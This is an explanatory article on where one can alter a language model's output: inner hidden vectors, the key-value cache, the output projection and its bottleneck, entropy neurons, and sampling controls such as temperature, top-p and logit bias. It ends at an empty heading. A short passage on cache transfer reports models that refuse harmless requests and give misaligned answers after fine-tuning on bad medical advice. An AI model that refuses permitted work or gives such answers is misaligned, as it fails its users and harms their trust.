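# Where to Intervene on a Language Model's Output: The Output Projection, Intermediate Layers and Token Sampling

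## How a language model produces one token, and where one can step in

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. To write a paragraph, the software around the network picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer ends. Most current large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers.

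People who want a language model to write differently can reword the prompt or retrain the network. They can also leave both alone and alter the computation while it runs, either by changing how the token is chosen or by changing the numbers the choice is based on. The point of intervention determines how far the effects reach and who can make the change. Following a single token from start to finish shows why.

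### One step, in order

*Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page on the inner workings of language models, uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the", where the expected continuation is "trumpet". A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers from other fields. The token numbers are only labels, so the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of hundreds to thousands of values learned in training. "Bank" starts with the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, and only the later layers distinguish the two meanings.

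Each token position then carries its vector up through the layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the hidden vector entering layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what that layer computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for the running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so someone who adds an extra vector at an intermediate layer can expect some of it to reach the final layer's output.

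The equation no longer fits every model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream several times wider, in which each position holds a small stack of vectors and learned matrices mix them between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most techniques for inspecting a model's insides assume a single stream. These techniques do not carry over directly to such designs.

Every layer has two halves. The feed-forward half works on each position alone. The other half, attention, is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, and it does so with several units, or heads, side by side. At each position a head multiplies the hidden vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ and turns the comparisons into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Then it adds up the values with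 those weights:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

One more matrix turns $r_i$ into the vector that the head adds to the stream at position $i$. The sum includes only position $i$ and earlier positions, so a new token cannot change anything the model has already computed for the tokens before it. The software can therefore store the old keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The model then runs only the newest token through the layers and gets everything it needs about earlier tokens from the cache.

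Some recent models keep a more compact record. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models that *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) examines, 24 of the 32 attention layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a separate entry for each one.

After the last layer, the position of the final prompt token ("the") holds the final vector. The model rescales this vector (final normalisation) and multiplies it by a large matrix, the output projection, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The sampler, which is ordinary software outside the network, then draws a token from this distribution or takes the most probable one. If it picks "trumpet", the number for that token becomes the next input. Its embedding passes through the layers, where attention reads the cached keys and values of "Miles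 Davis plays the", and the model produces the next distribution.

### Why the inner layers hold vectors and no probabilities

An intermediate layer does not produce a probability distribution over tokens. The model's final step is a softmax, which makes the output numbers positive and makes them sum to one. No intermediate layer ends with such a step, so the entries of a hidden vector can be any numbers, including negative ones. Ordinary training on text doesn't require hidden vectors to be distributions either. Its only penalty is $-\log p$ at each position, where $p$ is the probability the final distribution gave to the token that actually came next. A hidden vector also has the wrong length. In the smallest GPT-2, it has 768 entries, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

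Elhage and colleagues observe that, normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's output. Such a rotation can make a positive coordinate negative, so the coordinates can't be read as probabilities.

One can also multiply an inner vector by the output projection and apply the softmax. Lenses, the methods for translating inner vectors into token scores, start from this idea. This produces a distribution over tokens, but the training loss was never computed on it.

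Besides, the next token is not all that the vector is for. Later positions read keys and values that come from it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out how training produces vectors that serve both ends. The penalty for a text is a sum over its positions, and the model uses the same weights $\theta$ at all of them. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as they act at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the penalty at position $j$. The gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the weights, is then

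$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reinforce computations at position $i$ that help a later prediction, even if they contribute nothing to the prediction at $i$.

Wu and colleagues tested how much those terms matter by training models without them. On an artificial task, in which the right output was sometimes a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs, ordinary training led the model to compute each sine in advance, at a position that had no use for it. Models trained without the forward-looking terms did little or no better than one that always outputs zero. The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the terms (lower is better), while a version with no access to earlier tokens reached only 5.33. At this size, most of the information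 that later positions use seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token. The small part that serves only later positions grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, which is small by today's standards. The distinction hardly matters for editing hidden vectors, because in both cases the vector at one position holds information that later positions use.

It is less clear how far ahead that material extends. *Future Lens* (2023) used linear models to try to predict, from a single hidden vector, what the network will output several tokens later. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the first output token shares with the model's later final vectors. This dependence faded quickly on one task but held steady or rose beyond the next token on another.

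Another kind of evidence comes from using hidden vectors for tasks other than writing. Programs that sort or search documents often represent each text by one vector, which is called an embedding, as the vector of a single token is. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested such vectors from every layer of three small models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models were Pythia-410M, a transformer that predicts the next token; Mamba-370M, which predicts it without attention; and BERT-base, which fills in blanks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the training objective, which fits the account above,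 in which the vector near the top has to serve a single purpose.

The effect is weaker in newer and larger models. In these models, which vector one takes within a layer can matter more than the layer's depth. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on vectors from nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, over 24 classification tasks. Moving from the final layer to a point 60% of the way up changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points when they used the residual stream itself. The same move raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points when they used the rescaled copy of the stream that enters the feed-forward half of the layer.

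Both studies support the claim that inner vectors hold more than a guess at the next token, but they provide little evidence about where to intervene. A classifier may extract a text's topic from a vector even if the model barely uses that information, so a layer that is good to read from may be a poor place to intervene.

### Four places to act

One can intervene at four places between the prompt and the token. The first is a hidden vector in an inner layer, where adding a steering vector, for instance, pushes the text towards some property. The other three are the final hidden vector, which the last layer produces, the logits, and the way the sampler draws a token. Changes to a hidden vector are called internal interventions and alter the distribution only indirectly, while changes to the logits or the draw are called sampling interventions.

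| Place | What one changes | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Inner hidden vector | The residual stream after some layer, at one or more positions | The weights, and software that can alter vectors in mid-run |
| Final vector | The output of the last layer, before normalisation and projection | The same |
| Logits | The scores of some or all tokens | A programming interface that accepts a bias per token; for anything more elaborate, usually the weights |
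| Draw | The rule by which the sampler picks a token | A programming interface with sampling settings |

Where an outsider can step in depends on whether the model's maker publishes the weights. Barolo counts Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 among the open-weight models, and an outsider can act at all four places in those. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their main models closed. Their customers send text to a programming interface and can adjust only what the company exposes, which may be a setting for how random the draw is, a bias on listed tokens, or neither.

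The company that runs a closed model does not have this restriction. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) analyzes the case where an operator adds an outside score to each logit before sampling, so customers get text from a distribution other than the model's own.

### Two routes to later tokens

A change affects the rest of the text most obviously through the chosen token. If altered logits make the sampler pick "piano" instead of "trumpet", the model takes "piano" as input and continues from there. A change to the logits or the draw can affect later text only in this way. The same is true of a change to the final vector, even though it is an internal intervention, because no later layer can turn that vector into keys and values. If the sampler picks the same token it would have picked anyway, the change has no effect on what follows. If it picks a different one, the hidden vectors from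 then on are exactly those the untouched model would compute for the same text.

A change to an inner vector can also affect later positions through the key-value cache. If the change is made just after layer 20, every layer from 21 up computes its keys and values at that position from the altered vector. The software stores these keys and values, and later positions use them. The entries for layer 20 and below don't change, nor do any entries for earlier positions.

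Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, isolated this route. They asked Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, to pick an integer between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. They then raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 at only the last position before the answer, which added a small vector to the residual stream there. The model now answered 15. Both answers begin with the token "1", so when the model chose the second digit, the visible text was the same in both runs and the edit was no longer being applied. The runs differed only in the cached keys and values of layers 30 to 35 at that earlier position. Swapping those entries between the runs exactly swapped the second-digit probabilities and the answer. Layers 32 and 33 alone accounted for about 68% of the shift, and the values accounted for far more of it than the keys.

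The effect was small. Without the edit, "7" was about 1.48 times as probable as "5" for the second digit; with the edit, it was 0.97 times as probable. This changed the answer because the two digits were nearly tied to begin with, and Huang and Liu had chosen this prompt out of eighteen because it was the one where the answer changed. On another prompt, where "7" was far more probable, the same neuron still shifted the odds through the cache, but the model still answered 17. The experiment shows that an edit can affect a later token through the cache, but not how often this changes the output text.

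Larger differences in the cache can transfer whole habits of behaviour. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on twelve tasks, then had each original model write answers while reading its fine-tuned copy's cache. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred well. The harmful behaviour that a model learns from training on bad medical advice transferred in part. One fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while its original never did, and the original with the fine-tuned cache did so 4.8% of the time. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed data format mostly did not transfer, because they depended on the weights used while writing the answer.

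Anyone making an internal intervention must therefore choose when to apply it as well as at which layer. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) distinguishes edits applied throughout the prompt and answer from edits that stop once the model has read the prompt. Prompt-only edits influence the answer only through what the edited prompt leaves in the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values directly, once, before the model starts to write. This requires the same access as any other internal intervention.

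This kind of influence lasts only as long as the cache. If the software discards the cache and rebuilds it from the text without reapplying the edit, for example when a user returns to a conversation the next day, the altered keys and values are lost and only the chosen tokens remain.

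## The output projection: from the final vector to token scores

An edit to an inner layer, whether it acts at the current position or through the cache, changes the text only if it changes the scores that the output projection computes at the end. This matrix, $W_U$, has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and each row has $d$ entries, as many as a hidden vector. If $h$ is the final vector, the logits are

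$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h), \qquad z_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

where $w_i$ is the row for token $i$. Each logit is a dot product: one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A token gets a high score when its row points in much the same direction as the vector.

The final normalisation comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which most newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

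$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of learned weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Normalization gives every vector the same length before it is multiplied by $\gamma$, so doubling $h$ does not change the logits.

Written out, the softmax is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $e^{z_i + c} = e^c e^{z_i}$ and the factor $e^c$ cancels from the softmax fraction. A logit of 12 therefore can't be interpreted without the other logits, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, with $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$.

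### An example with four tokens

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a final vector with two entries, $h = (2, 1)$, and leave out the normalisation.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.42 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.38 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| run | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 17.40, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. "Cat" and "dog" have similar rows, so they get similar scores from almost any vector.

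If the logit of "the" rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.03. "The" is now as probable as "cat". The other three probabilities have all shrunk by the same factor, so "cat" is still 1.11 times as probable as "dog".

The usual measure of how far such a change moves the distribution is the KL divergence. With $p$ for the old distribution and $q$ for the new one, it is

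$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the change to "the", it is 0.08 with natural logarithms. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.10, so anyone reporting a value needs to state which distribution came first.

KL divergence measures how much a distribution changes, but not how. Halving all four logits in the original example gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10. The divergence from the original is 0.05, more than half the divergence for "the", but the tokens stay in the same order.

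The training loss is a special case. If the text continues with "dog", the target distribution gives that token a probability of 1, and the sum reduces to $-\log 0.384$, or about 0.96.

### The size of the matrix

In real models $V$ is far larger than $d$. The table's figures for DeepSeek's model come from *DeepSeek-V4*, those for Mistral's from NVIDIA's software documentation, and those for Google's older Gemma 3 from the Gemma library's documentation.

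| Model | Vocabulary $V$ | Width $d$ | $V/d$ | Entries in $W_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18 | 927 million |
| Mistral Small 4 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 32 | 537 million |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | 102 | 671 million |

The model also needs a matrix of the same shape at its input, to look up an embedding for each token. Some models use one matrix for both purposes. Gemma 4 does, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, while Mistral Small 4 keeps two. Sharing helps most in small models with large vocabularies. A second matrix of 671 million entries would add substantially to the size of a model with about 4 billion parameters.

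Sharing also matters for edits to $W_U$ itself. Changing the row for "cat" changes how readily the model writes the word and, if the matrix is shared, also changes the embedding that enters the first layer whenever "cat" occurs in the text. Adding a bias to the token's logit instead leaves the embedding unchanged.

### What $d$ numbers cannot express

Because $V$ exceeds $d$, there are patterns of logits that no final vector can produce. Write $x$ for the normalised vector and $c_1, \dots, c_d$ for the columns of $W_U$. Then

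$$z = W_U x = x_1 c_1 + x_2 c_2 + \dots + x_d c_d$$

Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same $d$ fixed lists. The logits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens have $V-1$ independent differences, and the final vector can set at most $d$ of them freely. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is at most 7,168 of 129,279.

In the four-token example, no choice of $h$ can produce a distribution in which "cat" and "the" alone share the top place. Their logits would both have to equal some number $t$, which forces $h = (t, t)$ and gives "dog" a logit of $1.1t$ and "run" a logit of 0. If $t$ is positive, "dog" has a higher logit than both; if $t$ is negative, "run" does; and if $t$ is zero, all four tokens tie.

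*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives a similar example with real words. The rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, with king − queen = man − woman. If that held exactly, the logits would satisfy $z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$ for every final vector, and the probabilities of "king" and "woman" would have the same product as those of "queen" and "man". In a context where the next word could be "king" or "woman" but not "queen" or "man", the model could not make both suitable words likely while keeping the other two unlikely.

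Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) turned this limit into a theorem about language in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The theorem concerns a table $A$ with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log-probability in each cell. A model's logits for all those contexts are the product of a matrix with a final vector in each row and the transpose of $W_U$. The rank of that product (the number of independent rows) is at most $d$, and the free constant in each row can change the rank by no more than one. So if $d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are.

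Nobody can compute the rank of $A$, since the true probabilities of language are unknown. Yang and colleagues argued that it must be high because word choice depends so closely on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on American history. They proposed computing several final vectors for each position, applying the softmax to each, and averaging the resulting distributions. In the example above, averaging one distribution that strongly favours "cat" with one that strongly favours "the" produces the distribution that a single vector couldn't. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not help, because the average is still a single vector.

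On the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, this mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The models were recurrent networks, which preceded transformers, and their vectors had a few hundred entries. Later models have mostly kept the single projection and made $d$ larger.

The limit probably does little to restrict what such models can express. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. They place the rows of the projection matrix at different points on a circle and point the vector at the wanted token's row. As the vector grows from zero length, that token's probability rises continuously from $1/V$ towards 1, so some length gives the correct probability. Basri and Jacobs (2026),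 in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result from one token to the top $m$. Even a random projection matrix can give accurate probabilities for rather large $m$, a result they support with tests on random and trained matrices.

The errors therefore fall mainly on improbable tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) uses these errors to justify truncation, which excludes low-probability tokens from sampling. It also shows how to use $W_U$ during sampling to identify which tokens the bottleneck may have affected.

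### The same matrix in reverse

Godey and Artzi study a different effect of the mismatch between $V$ and $d$. During training, the error at the output must pass back through $W_U$ to reach the layers, and they argue that most of it is lost there.

The four-token example shows how. Suppose the right answer was "dog". The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the target, which gives

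$$g = (0.42,\; -0.62,\; 0.16,\; 0.03)$$

Lowering the logit of "cat" and raising that of "dog" would reduce the loss, but the gradient that reaches the final vector, $W_U^\top g$, is only $(-0.09, -0.01)$. The entries of $g$ for "cat" and "dog" are large but opposite in sign, and the two tokens' rows in $W_U$ are nearly parallel, so their contributions almost cancel. A small step of $h$ against this gradient misses the most important correction, because it raises the logit of "cat" slightly more than that of "dog". The loss still falls because the other two tokens lose probability. Measured by length, only about 8% of $g$ lies in directions that $W_U$ can pass back to $h$.

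Godey and Artzi measured the same thing in models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3) on 10,000 web documents. The part of the gradient that never reaches the final vector had 95–99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part still has roughly 14–31% of that length, not 1–5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 they report between the surviving and full gradients.

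Some of the gradient is unavoidably lost in passing back through $W_U$. One training step can change the table of logits, over all contexts, by a matrix of rank at most $2d$: $d$ from the change to the final vectors and $d$ from the change to $W_U$. The ideal change has a rank close to $V$ if many different tokens each occur as the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" does after "down-to-". But in Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient over a batch, so a matrix that favoured those directions could pass back a good share of it, though the trained matrices do not.

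To test whether this harms training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. The models all had six layers and a width of 4,096, and differed only in the output projection, which was built as a product of two thinner matrices so that its rank could not exceed a chosen value between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the model with rank 32, a sixteenfold speed-up. It averaged 50.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 42.0 for the rank-32 model. Most of that gain came at lower ranks, as the model with rank 2,048 already averaged 50.5.

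They also invented a trivial language, SpamLang, in which every text consists of one symbol repeated 64 times. A transformer of width 576 learned it easily with 1,024 symbols. With 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though suitable weights provably exist. Mixing several softmaxes, the 2017 remedy, wouldn't let more of the gradient pass back through the output layer, because the Jacobian of any function that turns a vector of $d$ entries into logits has a rank of at most $d$. Three attempts to repair the gradient without redesigning the output layer all slowed training.

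Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that the output projection restricts the gradient but disputes that this is harmful. A low-rank projection limits both what the model can predict and the gradient it learns from, so the experiment with eight models can't separate the two effects. Murugan instead computed the logits with the full matrix, updated that matrix normally, and reduced the rank only of the gradient sent back to the layers. In a model of width 96, halving the rank of this gradient raised the loss by 0.06, from 5.97, while halving the rank of the whole projection raised it by 0.18. On these figures, the restricted gradient caused about a third of the damage. Without the one run in five that Murugan also used to choose learning rates, however, the estimate is compatible with zero.

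The part of the gradient that never reaches the final vector still trains $W_U$. A training step moves each token's row of $W_U$ by an amount proportional to that token's entry in $g$, so in the example the row for "dog" moves towards $h$ and the row for "cat" moves away from it. When Murugan removed that part of the gradient from the update to $W_U$, the loss of an even smaller model rose from 2.26 to 2.89, the largest increase in that set of experiments.

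The SpamLang result also has a simpler explanation. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary, but each text contributes 64 of them, so the model saw only about five separate texts per symbol. Murugan trained a simple network on a related task with 128 occurrences of every symbol. It reached 100% accuracy when those occurrences came from 128 separate texts, but 27% when they came from two texts of length 64.

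Murugan's larger model has 2.3 million parameters, nearly a thousand times fewer than Godey and Artzi's, so the one-third share may not hold at scale. Deleting directions from the gradient that reaches the layers also differs from restoring the directions that don't reach them, and nobody has yet obtained a gain by restoring them. The compression is real, but how much it harms a full-sized model is still unknown. This doesn't affect how a trained model computes its logits. It does matter to someone who fits an edit to a hidden vector by gradient descent on the output, because that gradient also passes through $W_U$.

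### How a model adjusts its own confidence

A model's next-token distribution has to be sharp at some positions and flat at others. The direct way to flatten it is to shrink all the logits by the same factor, as a sampler does with a temperature above 1. Shortening $h$ inside the network would have the same effect, but the final normalisation restores its length.

Some models get around this by using directions that $W_U$ almost ignores. Suppose the vector in the earlier example has a third entry, so that $h = (2, 1, 0)$, and every token's row has a zero in the third place. Suppose also that the normalisation rescales each vector to length $\sqrt{5}$, the length $h$ already has. No token's score depends directly on the third entry, but adding 3.87 to it doubles the vector's length, so the normalisation halves every entry. The logits drop from 2, 1.9, 1 and −0.5 to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and −0.25.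 The probabilities become 0.35, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10, so "cat" is still the most likely token, but by a smaller margin.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced this mechanism in trained networks. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward half of a layer. When active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer whose vectors were unusually long but had hardly any direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons had to be doing something useful.

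Stolfo and colleagues first used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the final vector by how strongly $W_U$ stretches them. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the strength falls sharply to almost nothing at around the 755th. The last dozen or so form a near-null space, where anything a layer adds barely changes the logits. The unusual neurons added their vectors almost entirely within this space.

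They then tested whether the neurons acted through the normalisation. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six neurons under study, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

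LLaMA2 7B has a similar group of neurons in its last layer, which act mainly on the 40 directions, out of 4,096, to which its output projection is least sensitive. Fixing these neurons' activations changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, but seldom changed which token was most likely. Stolfo and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in other models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and Gemma families. These neurons are called entropy neurons, a name that comes from earlier work on GPT-2.

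The behavior of entropy neurons on repeated text suggests what they do. When a passage occurs twice, a language model becomes very confident during the second copy, and a wrong guess made with high confidence is heavily penalized. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The activations of several entropy neurons changed markedly during the second copy. Capping one neuron's activation at its average from the first copy cut the entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse and the worst mistakes less severe, so it acts as a hedge against confident errors.

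Another group of neurons changes confidence by shifting each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's overall frequency. When Pythia 410M is unsure, its output tends to resemble the token frequencies in its training text, and these neurons control how closely. One of them unexpectedly brought the output closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Apparently, without this neuron the model would predict common tokens even more often than they occur in the training text.

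If entropy neurons depend on the normalisation, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement to let it recover. The finished models' loss was only slightly higher, by 0.03 to 0.10, on a filtered set of test texts.

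In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons. This changed the original model's loss but not that of the model without normalisation. The effect was weaker in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, so fine-tuning explains some of the decline, but only removing normalisation eliminated the effect.

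The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. In the largest model, GPT-2 XL, average loss on an unfiltered collection of texts jumped from 2.4 to 130, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to extreme confidence on a handful of sequences. They doubt that the silenced neurons account for all of the overconfidence, since other parts of the network must also handle inputs of more varied length.

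Researchers often estimate what one part of a network contributes to a token's score by multiplying that part's output by $W_U$ and treating the divisor in the normalisation as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared such estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the actual effect of removing each head's output from the final vector. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in the version without normalisation. Estimates for a vector added to the stream can be wrong in the same way, because adding it also changes the divisor for everything already there.

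## Changing the scores or the draw after the projection

After the output projection produces the logits, software can add to them, rescale them or exclude tokens. Most of these changes take almost no computing time. Programs that run language models share a few of these controls, and their effects depend on the settings and sometimes on the order in which the program applies them.

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is often used for open-weight models, first adjusts the logits of particular tokens, for example with biases and masks. It then divides all the logits by the temperature, discards unlikely tokens with top-k, top-p and min-p, in that order, and draws a token from the rest.

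### From the logits to the draw

A logit bias adds a number $b$ to one token's score. This multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, so its probability changes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

The four tokens from the previous section, "cat", "dog", "the" and "run", had logits of 2, 1.9, 1 and −0.5. Adding a bias of −1 to the logit for "cat" lowers its probability from 0.42 to 0.21. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, allows biases from −100 to 100 and notes that the extremes should ban a token or force its selection. The interface also has two penalties for repetition, one that grows with the number of times a token has already occurred and one that depends only on whether it has occurred.

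Biases act on tokens, so suppressing a word is awkward. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "however" with and without a leading space, and for the capitalized versions, so a ban has to list them all. Even then, the model can build the word from shorter tokens.

A hard mask sets the logits of all tokens outside a permitted set $S$ to minus infinity. The softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

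$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is then $-\log P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens before the mask. A mask that removes only tokens with little total probability therefore barely changes the distribution. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, is infinite because $q$ gives zero probability to tokens that $p$ allows.

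Temperature divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $1/T$. "Cat" is about 12 times as probable as "run" at temperature 1, 148 times at 0.5 and 3.5 times at 2. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the formula's limit as $T$ approaches zero would split the probability between them, but software typically takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary.

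The bias is added before the scores are divided by the temperature, so the temperature divides the bias too. In the previous section, a bias of 1 on "the" doubled the word's probability. At temperature 0.5, the same bias raises that probability fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.35.

The remaining three controls are masks whose permitted tokens depend on the distribution. They exist because small risks add up over a long text. If "run" would be a mistake and has a 0.035 probability of being sampled, and every position carries a similar risk, a 100-token text has a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake.

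Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens regardless of the model's confidence, which varies a good deal from one position to the next. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that, across 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, less than 0.01% of the probability lay outside the top ten tokens at the median position. At such a position, a $k$ of 50 keeps dozens of tokens that have almost no probability, while at an open-ended position the same $k$ may exclude good words.

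Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adapts the number instead. The software sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the shortest run from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p compares each token with the leader and keeps it if

$$p_i \ge m \cdot p_{\max}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad z_i \ge z_{\max} - T\log\frac{1}{m}$$

With $m = 0.1$, the sampler keeps a token if it has at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The second form applies when the software has already divided the scores by the temperature. In that case, a higher temperature lets more tokens through.

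The table applies each control on its own to the four-token example.

| Setting | cat | dog | the | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Bias of −1 on "cat" | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Mask on "cat" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
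| Top-p with $p = 0.9$ | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Min-p with $m = 0.1$ | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

To draw a token, the sampler takes a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and picks the token at which the total first exceeds that number. With the number 0.85 and no other settings, it picks "the". At temperature 0.5, the same number gives "dog". Fixing the random numbers therefore reproduces a text only if the distributions also stay exactly the same.

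### When the order changes the result

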